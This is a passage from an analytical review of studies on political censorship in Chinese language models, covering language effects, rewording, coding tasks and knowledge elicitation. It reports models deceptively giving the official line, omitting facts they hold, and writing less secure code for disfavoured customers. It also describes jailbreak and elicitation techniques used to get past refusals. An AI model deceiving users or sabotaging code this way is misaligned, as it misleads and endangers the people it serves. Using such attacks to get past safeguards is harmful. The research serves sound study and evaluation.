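*China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) reports the clearest evidence that censorship increased. The non-profit SpeechMap put the same 50 questions to three successive DeepSeek models, and the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% for V3 to 30% for R1 and 2% for R1-0528, while English answers became slightly more open. Because the questions were the same, the direction of the change is easier to trust than a comparison between studies. However, the set is small enough that each question accounts for 2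 percentage points.

The pattern does not hold after R1-0528. In December 2025, CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. By then it had also tested DeepSeek's later V3.1, so at least one newer DeepSeek model censored less by this measure. Kimi K2 Thinking, released more than five months after R1-0528, only matched its level of censorship. This evidence shows that not every new model censors more, but it does not show that Chinese models in general have become freer.

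*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) put 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects to three later models: R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 (from the Chinese company MiniMax) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. All three scored below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

They had chosen these questions to be hard, starting with 960 and keeping those that Qwen3-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, answered least accurately, with a limit on how many could come from any one subject. A score below 30 therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3.5-397B gets most questions about Chinese politics wrong. We also can't use the test to decide whether Qwen became more censored between the two generations, because the selection puts the older model at a disadvantage. The results do show that the problem is not limited to Qwen3-32B, since the models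 that MiniMax and DeepSeek built separately also did badly on these questions.

AI judges add to the uncertainty. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers in this test against a list of facts that Casademunt and colleagues had drawn from GPT-4.1-mini. A brief but honest answer loses points for the facts it leaves out, and a judge may not be able to tell brevity from censorship. Length has the opposite effect on CAISI's measure, because a longer answer has more room for party talking points. A company's new model could therefore look more honest than its old one on the first test and more censored on CAISI's just because it writes more.

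A judge's small errors also matter more when censorship is rare. Naseh and colleagues counted 8,686 of V3's answers as uncensored. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of them would add about 430 cases, a third as many as the official-line answers they found. The same judge could hardly change R1's result, because R1 gives so few frank answers to misjudge. Comparisons between two lightly censored models are therefore the least reliable, and readers could mistake a change of judge between studies for a change in the models.

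There is little evidence about censorship in DeepSeek V4. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covers its capabilities and cost but contains no censorship results. The online *Model Audit* includes V4 Pro and the earlier V3.2, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its researchers asked each model 828 political questions in English and Chinese, and an AI judge picked the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the leader, country or institution in question. On questions about China, every model tended to give the more favourable answer in Chinese. This test compares each model only with itself in another language, so a model that repeated the official line equally in both would show no difference.

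## Does the censorship hold when the language changes?

R1's censorship has appeared in every language researchers have tested, though it is weaker in some than in others. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 English prompts into Chinese, Korean and Farsi. They gave the translations to R1 and used GPT-4.1 to decide which answers were censored.

| Language | Censored answers | Open refusals among them |
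|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by construction) | 2.7% (about 270) |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% (about 2) |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% (about 5) |

In all four languages, nearly every censored answer followed the official line. If only refusals were counted, R1 would appear to hardly censor in Chinese.

### Why English is no baseline here

The English rate is 100% only because the researchers selected prompts that R1 had censored in English. R1's answers vary from run to run, so a second English run would probably come out a little below 100%. The difference of 0.43 percentage points between English and Chinese is therefore not evidence that the language affects censorship. The set also leaves out every question that R1 censors in Chinese but answers in English. If there are many of these, R1 censors more in Chinese than in English, and this test can't detect it.

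Chinese, Korean and Farsi are easier to compare, because the researchers did not select prompts by R1's behaviour in any of the three. The 38-point gap between Chinese and Farsi is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the translations. Most of the prompts began as social media posts, and a translation that loses the slang or sarcasm may also lose whatever triggered the censorship. GPT-4.1 may also be worse at recognising the official line in Farsi.

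A fairer test would use questions that nobody had filtered by R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues have such a set, the 2,880 questions they wrote to compare subjects, but they report results for it only in English. A tester could translate these questions into the other languages and run each version several times. The tester could also write some questions in Chinese, Korean or Farsi first and translate them into English, so that English doesn't always have the more natural wording.

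### Fixed questions in several languages

SpeechMap, the non-profit whose 50 questions showed DeepSeek's models becoming more censored in Chinese, also asked those questions in English and Finnish. An AI judge classified each answer as complete, evasive or refused. Finnish served as a control because a Chinese company has little reason to write political training examples in it, so any censorship in Finnish has probably carried over from other languages.

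Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, described the May 2025 results in his newsletter. R1 refused and evaded more than Alibaba's Qwen3 in all three languages. Qwen3 answered about 60% of the English questions honestly. Its censorship in English depended heavily on the subject. It refused anything that mocked Xi Jinping or mentioned Tiananmen, but on Hong Kong or China's claim to be a democracy it explained the party's position instead.

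R1-0528 shows a sharper split between languages. When the China Media Project asked it in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it answered in detail. When asked the same question in Chinese, it said that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Questions about Boris Johnson's time in office and free expression in India had similar results. None of these subjects is especially sensitive in China, and the model plainly had the information. It seems to have learned to answer political questions in Chinese like a foreign ministry spokesman, whichever country they concern.

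The split did not extend to territorial claims. In English, both versions of R1 produced the claim that Arunachal Pradesh, a state administered by India, had belonged to China since ancient times.

Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship is more confined to Chinese than R1's. In CAISI's test, its answers agreed with almost four times as many party talking points in Chinese as in English. R1's censorship affected its answers to most of the Korean and Farsi prompts. How far censorship spreads across languages seems to depend on the developer, although the tests count different things.

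### Is the developer's origin more important than the language?

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares the effect of language with the effect of where a model was made. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

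Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, law or organisation. The researchers took the subjects from social media posts China had censored, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and reports by Human Rights Watch. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, but obtained fewer from Ernie Bot. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They translated English replies into Chinese first, so that the same rule applied to both languages.

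Models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The article shows the English rates only in a graph. The researchers did not test Ernie Bot in English, so the comparison of languages includes only three Chinese models.

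The Chinese models also refused in English, far more often than the American models did. Pan and Xu use this to argue that gaps in the training data are not the main cause of the refusals. Because censors delete such material, the Chinese internet contains little about many protests and dissidents, and a model trained on what is left might reproduce the gaps without anyone intending it. If this were the main cause, they reason, the refusals should be concentrated in Chinese.

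Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive questions from the same list, on subjects such as China's charity law, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Xi Jinping. The Chinese models refused these much less, and the gap with American models shrank. A model that was merely weaker, or built for users with different tastes, should have differed on these questions too. Pan and Xu conclude that companies probably restrict political answers deliberately to comply with government rules, but caution that an observational study can't prove the cause.

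### How well the argument holds up

Comparing languages gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because a model doesn't keep a separate store of facts for each language. If BaiChuan's pre-training text contained almost nothing about a dissident in any language, it would fail to describe him in either English or Chinese. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This looks more like a guess by a model that lacked the facts than the result of an instruction to hide them.

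The refusal rule has the same problem. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know" and "I do not have", so a short admission of ignorance counts as a refusal.

The 30 less sensitive questions do not rule out ignorance either. The researchers picked them by judgement and then confirmed that Baidu's search engine returned information about the subjects. Because this information is available on the Chinese internet, a model trained on that material should know more about these subjects than about the sensitive ones, and so refuse less, even if its developer never trained it to censor anything.

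But other evidence supports Pan and Xu. American models also learn from Chinese web pages, yet they almost never refused in Chinese. Censored text can leave a model uninformed, but is unlikely to teach it to apologise as an AI assistant. A model learns that kind of apology in post-training, or a filter inserts it. Most of the refusals are therefore probably deliberate, though an unknown share come from missing knowledge. Asking the same models about equally obscure dissidents from other countries would help estimate that share.

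Even a deliberate refusal may not come from the model's weights. Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so filters may have produced some of the refusals. This matters little to their argument about government influence, but it means their refusal rates don't measure trained censorship.

DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, while R1 openly refused almost none of the translated prompts, answering with the official line instead. Pan and Xu identify the model only as "DeepSeek", so it may not have been R1. Filtering in the API could also have raised the number of refusals, and so could the questions, many of which name a dissident or a protest in one short sentence.

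Some of the question pairs in the full list published by Pan and Xu are not equivalent. One question uses "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English but the milder "June Fourth incident" in Chinese. Another uses "internet commentators" in Chinese but "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for paid pro-government commentators, in English. Blunter English wording might raise the English refusal rate and make the gap between the languages look smaller than it is. Most of the pairs match closely, so the effect on the averages is probably small.

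### When English answers look worse

Some tests have found more censorship in English than in Chinese. In the Taiwan test by Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, a model passed a question if its answer acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself and avoided a set list of phrases associated with Beijing's position.

| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
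| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |

The data are too limited to support Ko's suggestion that Chinese developers tuned their models to spread Beijing's message to English speakers. For Qwen and Kimi the difference is a single question, and MiniMax's scores differ in the opposite direction.

Only DeepSeek Chat shows a sizeable gap. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko reports that this is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the test he used relies on an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases. If each of the four questions were equally likely to favour either language, the chance of all four favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

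The scoring may also affect the results. An answer fails if it contains the phrase "One China principle", even if it only explains what Beijing believes. A balanced English answer that sets out both governments' positions could therefore fail.

Ko asked the Chinese-language questions in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified Chinese, so the Chinese scores in Ko's test might have been lower in Simplified characters.

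Another test of one of these models, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result. A developer known as xlr8harder gave it 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on internet censorship. The model was "quite compliant" in English but carried out only about half of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI’s answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Both results can be true, because a model can readily write in English about internet censorship and still describe Taiwan as part of China.

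Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports how a Qwen model answered in different languages when asked whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens the country's national security. In Chinese and Danish, the model openly discussed how the state steers public opinion, but its English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This shows that English isn't always the freer language, though a single question can't show how often this happens.

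In the oldest of these reports, on Alibaba's Qwen2, Willison (2024) quotes the developer Leonard Lin, who found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions. This seems to contradict Pan and Xu, but it resembles what happened to R1's refusals in translation. Qwen2's Chinese replies varied widely in tone, and some may have followed the official line. Without a count of how many did, Lin's result doesn't show that Qwen2 was less censored in Chinese.

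### Why the language might matter

One explanation is that developers do most of their political post-training in Chinese, less in English and very little in other languages. Naseh and colleagues suggest something similar for R1. The latest Chinese standard also gives developers a reason to work this way, since it calls for test questions only in the languages a service supports.

DeepSeek's successive releases are the best evidence for this. R1 and R1-0528 were both built on the same pre-trained V3 model, yet R1-0528 was much more censored than R1 in SpeechMap's Chinese test and slightly less censored in English. Their shared pre-training can't explain the difference. A service filter is also an unlikely cause, because many of the new answers repeated the official line rather than giving error messages. DeepSeek must have changed something in the later training that affected Chinese far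 more than English.

Differences in pre-training text could also matter. Chinese state media supply much more text in Chinese than in most other languages, so a model may learn to associate Chinese with the government's view. As this explanation predicts, the difference also appears in models whose developers have no duty to follow Chinese rules. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored two points lower in Chinese on Ko's test.

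A Chinese model that is somewhat friendlier to Beijing when it answers in Chinese may therefore be doing only what American models do. To find out how much of the difference between languages its developer added, a tester should subtract the difference that American models show on the same questions. This would barely change Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because American models rarely refused, but it could matter a good deal in tests of tone or framing.

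Pre-training text less convincingly explains R1's answers in Farsi. Chinese state media probably account for little of the Farsi on the internet, yet R1 gave the official line in Farsi thousands of times. It must have carried that response over from other languages, which suggests that the censorship depends partly on a question's meaning, not only on particular Chinese or English words.

Weaker ability in Farsi might explain why R1 censored less in it than in Chinese. Qwen3's pre-training data covered 119 languages and dialects, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, but a model doesn't become equally good at every language it is trained on. R1 may fail to recognise a sensitive question in Farsi and write a vague or confused answer, which a classifier could mark as uncensored. Naseh and colleagues do not report how accurate the uncensored Farsi answers were, so it is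 unclear whether R1's censorship really weakens in Farsi or whether most of these answers were poor, in which case users gain little by switching to Farsi. Weak ability can't explain differences between Chinese and English, since these models handle both languages well.

Testing the same model before and after post-training would help to separate these explanations. A gap between languages that exists before post-training must come from the text or the model's ability, while a gap that appears later must come from post-training. A control question would also help, such as one about the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980. If, in Farsi, R1 describes Gwangju accurately but not Tiananmen, its Farsi is good enough and the problem is specific to the subject. If it describes both badly, the cause may be its Farsi or its knowledge.

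## Does the censorship hold when the wording, task or context changes?

R1 censored nearly all of the questions that researchers translated into Chinese, which a list of English trigger words could not have caused. But each translation was still a direct question about the same subject. People also reword questions within a language, ask a model to summarise an article, or mention a sensitive name in an unrelated request, such as one for computer code. R1 does not react to all of these changes in the same way.

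### Rewording the question

*1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, which reports a test from January 2025, is an early source for the claim that DeepSeek's censorship is superficial. Ian Webster, a co-founder of Promptfoo, whose software looks for weaknesses in AI models, called the censorship "crude" and "brittle". He started from a few questions and generated the rest to get 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each sensitive subject. R1 censored about 85% of them, counting a response as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning.

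Webster then ran automated attack tools on the censored prompts. These tools rewrite a prompt repeatedly until the model answers. Some hold a whole conversation with the model, which can itself make it more honest. He reported that the tools got past the censorship easily, and speculated that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

He gives no success rate for the attacks, and his prompts are a poor sample of political questions. Naseh and colleagues built their own set instead of using the 1,156 prompts he published, because many were harmful requests and o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. (He probably published only the prompts that R1 had censored, since 1,156 is exactly 85% of 1,360.) One prompt asked how to evade media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. When an attack gets an answer to a prompt like this, it may have got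 past R1's ordinary safety training rather than its political censorship.

The 83% doesn't rule out political censorship in R1. R1 replied to the broadcasting prompt by reciting Beijing's claim to Taiwan, which would be an odd response if it were declining only because the broadcasts were illegal. Two models can decline the same prompt for different reasons, and a count of declined prompts doesn't distinguish between them.

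Some of the changes that got R1 to answer also changed what the question was about. For example, if a question about China is changed to ask about North Korea, R1 gives an answer about North Korea. This shows that R1's censorship is specific to China, but not that it depends on wording.

In 66 of Naseh and colleagues' 96 categories, R1 censored all 30 ordinary questions, even though each was worded differently. This suggests that a slight change of wording isn't enough to get an answer.

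Both results can be true, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose R1 censors 95% of the ways to ask about a subject and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks once has a 5% chance of an answer. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one answer, and with 50 wordings the chance rises to 92%. Attack tools should do better, since they can build on what failed. Readers can therefore infer little from Webster's result about how R1 responds to a person who asks a question in their own words, or from the category rates about how well its censorship resists attack.

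*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* measures how often each model refuses a plain political request and how well it keeps refusing when the same request is disguised by paraphrase. Several Chinese models had refusal rates near the top of the range for plain requests but were much less consistent in refusing disguised ones. Only Claude and Gemini did well on both measures, although neither refused the most. Across all the models, the refusal rate for plain requests barely predicted whether refusals would survive a paraphrase.

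This supports the word "brittle" better than the Promptfoo test does, but it still concerns wording designed to get past the model. A model can also reply to a disguised request without answering it. In the same paper, 23% of the Chinese-language political answers were deflections.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the simpler experiment of writing a few dozen neutral versions of one political question, asking a model each version several times, and doing the same with a comparable question that is not sensitive in China. Without the repeats, a new wording may seem to get past the censorship when the old wording would also have done so on a second try.

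### Summaries and translations

Naseh and colleagues also tested whether R1 censors sensitive material when asked to summarise or translate it rather than answer questions. They gave it the 1,965 deleted Chinese articles from China Digital Times and 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship in either task.

R1 evidently does not censor every mention of a forbidden subject. The researchers suggest that direct questions are more likely to trigger the censorship than instructions to perform a task. This would make sense if DeepSeek's political training consisted mainly of questions paired with approved answers, because it would then have included few examples of refusing to summarise. DeepSeek has not published that training data, so this explanation is a guess.

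Length could also explain the difference. The questions R1 censored averaged about 45 tokens (words or fragments of words), while a news article usually runs to hundreds or thousands, so a sensitive name makes up a far larger share of a question than of an article. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask R1 to summarise a two-sentence passage about 1989, or put a direct question at the end of a long article.

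The test also doesn't show how R1 handles Chinese source texts, because GPT-4o translated the deleted articles into English first. The translation may have removed slang, sarcasm or coded terms that Chinese readers would recognise at once.

Naseh and colleagues' two categories of censorship don't cover omissions or softened wording, so they would miss a summary that drops the deaths from an article on the Tiananmen killings, or a translation that turns "massacre" into "incident". *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models that omit information, change the subject or substitute a state narrative, and argues that checks for standard refusal phrases miss such answers. Those examples are replies to political prompts, so they aren't evidence that R1 softens summaries, but they show what testers should look for.

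A stricter test of summaries would be to list the main facts in each article, then count how many appear in R1's summary and how many in a non-Chinese model's summary. For translations, a bilingual reader could compare the sensitive terms one by one.

An editor who uses R1 to summarise English reports about China is unlikely to get a refusal, but should check the summary for missing facts. Other tasks are more likely to fail. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B carried out only about half of the Chinese-language requests for writing critical of the government, and R1 often refuses to write ordinary computer code when told that a banned group will use it.

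### Political names in coding requests

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write worse code, or none, for customers the Chinese government dislikes, even when the task involves no political questions or facts, such as building a login page.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the earliest and largest of these tests. The cybersecurity company ran the full R1 without DeepSeek's filters and gave it 50 coding tasks. A system prompt told R1 that it was writing code and, in most versions, named the customer, for example a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The team ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. Its accuracy was 91%, measured against a human's verdicts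 on 85 of the replies.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's code was vulnerable with no customer named, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% relative increase as almost 50%. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports it as 50% more security vulnerabilities, but CrowdStrike measured how often the code was vulnerable, not how many flaws it contained.

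The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks because CrowdStrike had 120 versions of the system prompt to compare with the baseline. If all the replies were independent, a gap this large between two groups of 250 replies would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four versions should differ this much even if the customer made no difference. The company also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet in general. These are more convincing than the single example, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

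The refusals are clearer evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning text, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so no filter could have caused this. R1 usually responds to political questions with empty reasoning, but these refusals included reasoning, so Webster's check for missing reasoning would have counted them as answers.

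R1's refusals to write code are hard to reconcile with the idea that only direct questions trigger its censorship. Its refusals may depend on whom the work would help. A summary is for an unnamed reader, while a working website would directly help Falun Gong. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* gives this idea some support, since it found that refusals rose with a request's potential to help people act collectively, but no one has tested the idea on R1.

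#### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026 for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The table below shows how often each model refused US agencies' coding jobs that Beijing would oppose, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) lists these refusal rates by model. The last column compares the security of an administration program written for a US government agency with that of the same program written for an unnamed customer.

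| Model | Refused politically sensitive coding jobs | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | +20% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | +130% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | +5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | −18% |

Many of the jobs were military, and a model may decline weapons work for anyone, so the refusals were not necessarily censorship. To check, Booz Allen wrote parallel jobs about Russia. It claims in its technical appendix that every Chinese model always carried out the Russian version and refused the Chinese one, but DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8% contradicts this. The appendix also lists 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. The two without a counterpart are the whistleblower app and a communications app for Uyghurs, which are the closest to the subjects that China censors.

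Only Qwen's change in code quality stands out. The score for Claude, which had no Chinese political training, moved by 18% in the other direction, so MiniMax's 20% and DeepSeek's 5% may just be normal variation between prompts. Qwen's 130% comes from one program, and Booz Allen repeated its key tests at most 15 times per scenario. The company ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and attributes the difference to refusals. Refusals can hardly explain a gap that large, since even on the politically sensitive jobs the five models refused only 35% of the time on average.

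#### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, an Israeli startup, followed up the Qwen result with a stricter measure, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). The company ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder itself and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the customer's name changed. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted the app as hackable if at least one worked.

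The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The attacks succeeded against 70% of the American apps and 59% of the Chinese ones, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is the relative difference between the two rates. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the apps exposed users' secrets to other users 28% more often.

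Working exploits are better evidence of insecure code than a language model's assessment. But the comparison uses only one kind of app, and chance alone would produce an 11-point gap between two groups of 190 about 2% of the time. BaxBench normally scores only apps that pass a full functional test. Hirundo dropped that condition because it would have excluded most of the apps this small model wrote, so the count includes many that did not fully work.

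Without a comparison to a neutral customer, the two rates also can't show whether the model writes worse code for Americans or better code for Chinese customers. Hirundo made that comparison in a test that added an instruction to write secure code, and the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral customer's. This result is based on only 70 American apps.

Hirundo then edited the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Luria takes this as the first proof that the problem is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already found its effect in R1's weights without any filter. The edit suggests that the political behaviour and the weaker code are connected, though a gap this close to chance could also shrink in a second run without any edit. An edit of similar size unrelated to politics would have been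 a useful control.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security products, and Hirundo sells the kind of editing that it says fixed Qwen. In the same report, Booz Allen asks the US government to ban Chinese models and advertises its own tools for evaluating foreign ones. Their numbers may still be right, but someone without a commercial interest needs to replicate them.

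### Did the censorship spread, or is the weaker code a side effect?

The refusals to write code look like censorship that has spread to a new kind of task. They involve subjects that China suppresses, and the reason sometimes appears in the models' reasoning text. In one run, DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning text contained a statement that Falun Gong is banned in China, followed by a decision to decline.

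The weaker code is harder to explain. None of the companies has shown that a developer trained a model to write unsafe code for particular customers. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, and CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training is unlikely. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. Political training may have taught R1 to associate the words "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have affected its code.

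A model might also write worse code when it comes close to refusing. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax's reasoning text cited a rule against military work, but the model wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. If this happened often, the models that refuse most should also show the largest drop in quality. MiniMax and Qwen have the highest refusal rates and the largest increases in vulnerabilities, but four Chinese models are too few to establish a pattern. The explanation also works better for Falun Gong than for a US defence contractor, which is not a forbidden subject in China.

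Other evidence suggests that the effect isn't specific to Chinese censorship. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which summarises CrowdStrike's earlier results, lists the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan among the customers that received worse code. A model could easily learn negative associations with the Islamic State from American newspapers, so an American model might also write worse code for it, even without any political training by its developer.

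CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The company reports that its findings for R1 largely held for this model, often in a more extreme form. Yet the same model censored almost none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. A model can therefore write weaker code when the request includes certain customer names, even if it answers political questions freely. This effect may have come from R1's outputs, or it may already have been in Llama. Finding out which would require knowing how much the same names change the code of an ordinary Western model. CrowdStrike tested two such models, but its report gives their vulnerability rates only for requests without those names.

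## Is the withheld knowledge still in the model?

For well-known subjects, most of the facts that Chinese models deny or leave out are still in their weights. The strongest evidence comes from Casademunt and colleagues, who used 90 hard questions that three large Chinese models answered poorly. In their main experiments, they tested whether two smaller Qwen models, with the same weights, would produce the missing facts under other conditions.

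### How the test worked

The two models were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 candidate questions on the best-known aspects of subjects such as Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and COVID. To find the hardest questions, the team had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer 0 for falsehoods, 50 for a refusal or 100 for a correct answer. The team selected the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune its methods and the other 90 for the test.

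Under this rule, a question that Qwen3-32B always refuses averages 50. A question that gets three false answers and two correct ones averages 40, so it is more likely to make the list. The team preferred such mixed questions because an occasional correct answer shows that the model has the facts. But the rule did not require any correct answers, so it did not guarantee that the model had any hidden knowledge. A question that gets five false answers averages 0 and ranks at the top of the list, even if the model gave those answers because it lacked the facts.

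To get reference facts, the team had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This gave over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. One is that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08, the manifesto Liu Xiaobo helped write.

Each Qwen model then answered each question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each answer mentioned, contradicted or left out each fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

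### How many facts came out

The team tried several kinds of methods, including further training, adding earlier conversation to the context, writing the start of the model's reply, and changing its internal activations. For each model, the table compares normal use with the method that recovered the most facts.

| Model | Recovered in normal use | Recovered with the best method | Still contradicted | Never mentioned |
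|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | 7% | 12% |

Training on examples of honesty unrelated to China worked best for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Adding earlier questions and answers to the context worked best for Qwen3-32B and R1-0528, and having the model complete plain text instead of a chat worked best for the other two. The team tried only these last two kinds of method on the three largest models, so other methods might recover more from them.

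R1-0528 omits many facts that are still in the model. Its ten normal answers never mentioned 49% of the facts, but that share fell to 4% when the context included earlier conversation.

No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still contradicted a fifth of the facts. Even with the most effective method, 17% of Qwen3-32B's individual answers contained a falsehood, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

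GPT-4.1-mini recovered 98% of the facts, but that isn't a fair standard for other models because the facts came from its own answers. Another uncensored model would probably recover fewer, simply because it would mention different details. The gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's 73% and GPT-4.1-mini's 98% therefore overstates how much Qwen still withholds or never learned.

### Could the facts have come from the added data?

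In each honesty training example, an assistant answered a question, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The user then asked whether the answer had been honest and unbiased, and the assistant replied truthfully. The team trained the model only on that last reply. Such examples can teach a model to be more candid, but they can't teach it facts such as when Liu Xiaobo was detained or what Charter 08 demanded. If the model states these facts after the training and the question didn't supply them, it must have learned them before the training.

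Qwen3-32B wrote the honesty examples, so the facts did not come from a Western model either. The source matters because training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, while training on the same instructions with answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. The original Alpaca answers may have both weakened the models' censorship and shifted them towards non-Chinese values.

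Adding conversation to the context also makes the censored model more honest. This is similar evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, and it doesn't require changing the weights. Casademunt and colleagues added questions from TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions, with truthful answers that the censored model itself had written. Random chat on unrelated subjects also raised honesty notably, so much of the gain probably comes from the longer context rather than the examples of honesty. The team suggests that the censorship may work best on single questions and weaken in longer conversations.

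Some of the recovered facts can be guessed with little knowledge. One question is about an incident in the Hong Kong metro on 31 August 2019 that became "a focal point for rumors and distrust". One of its reference facts is that videos circulated widely on social media, which a model could guess from the question. A fact counts as recovered if one of ten answers states it and the other nine don't contradict it, so one correct guess is enough. The link between Charter 08 and Charter 77 is much harder to guess. A tester could measure how much guessing contributes by asking similar questions about invented incidents and counting how often the model produces equally plausible details.

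### Can the models recognise their own false answers?

If a model has the facts, it might also be able to identify its censored answer as false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. They scored each model by averaging the share of false answers it rejected and the share of true answers it accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

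Qwen3-32B scored 86%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 92% on the same answers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 83%, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% on its answers. The 8B model was good at catching falsehoods but also rejected 29% of the true answers. That figure is uncertain by about nine points because the model had given few true answers.

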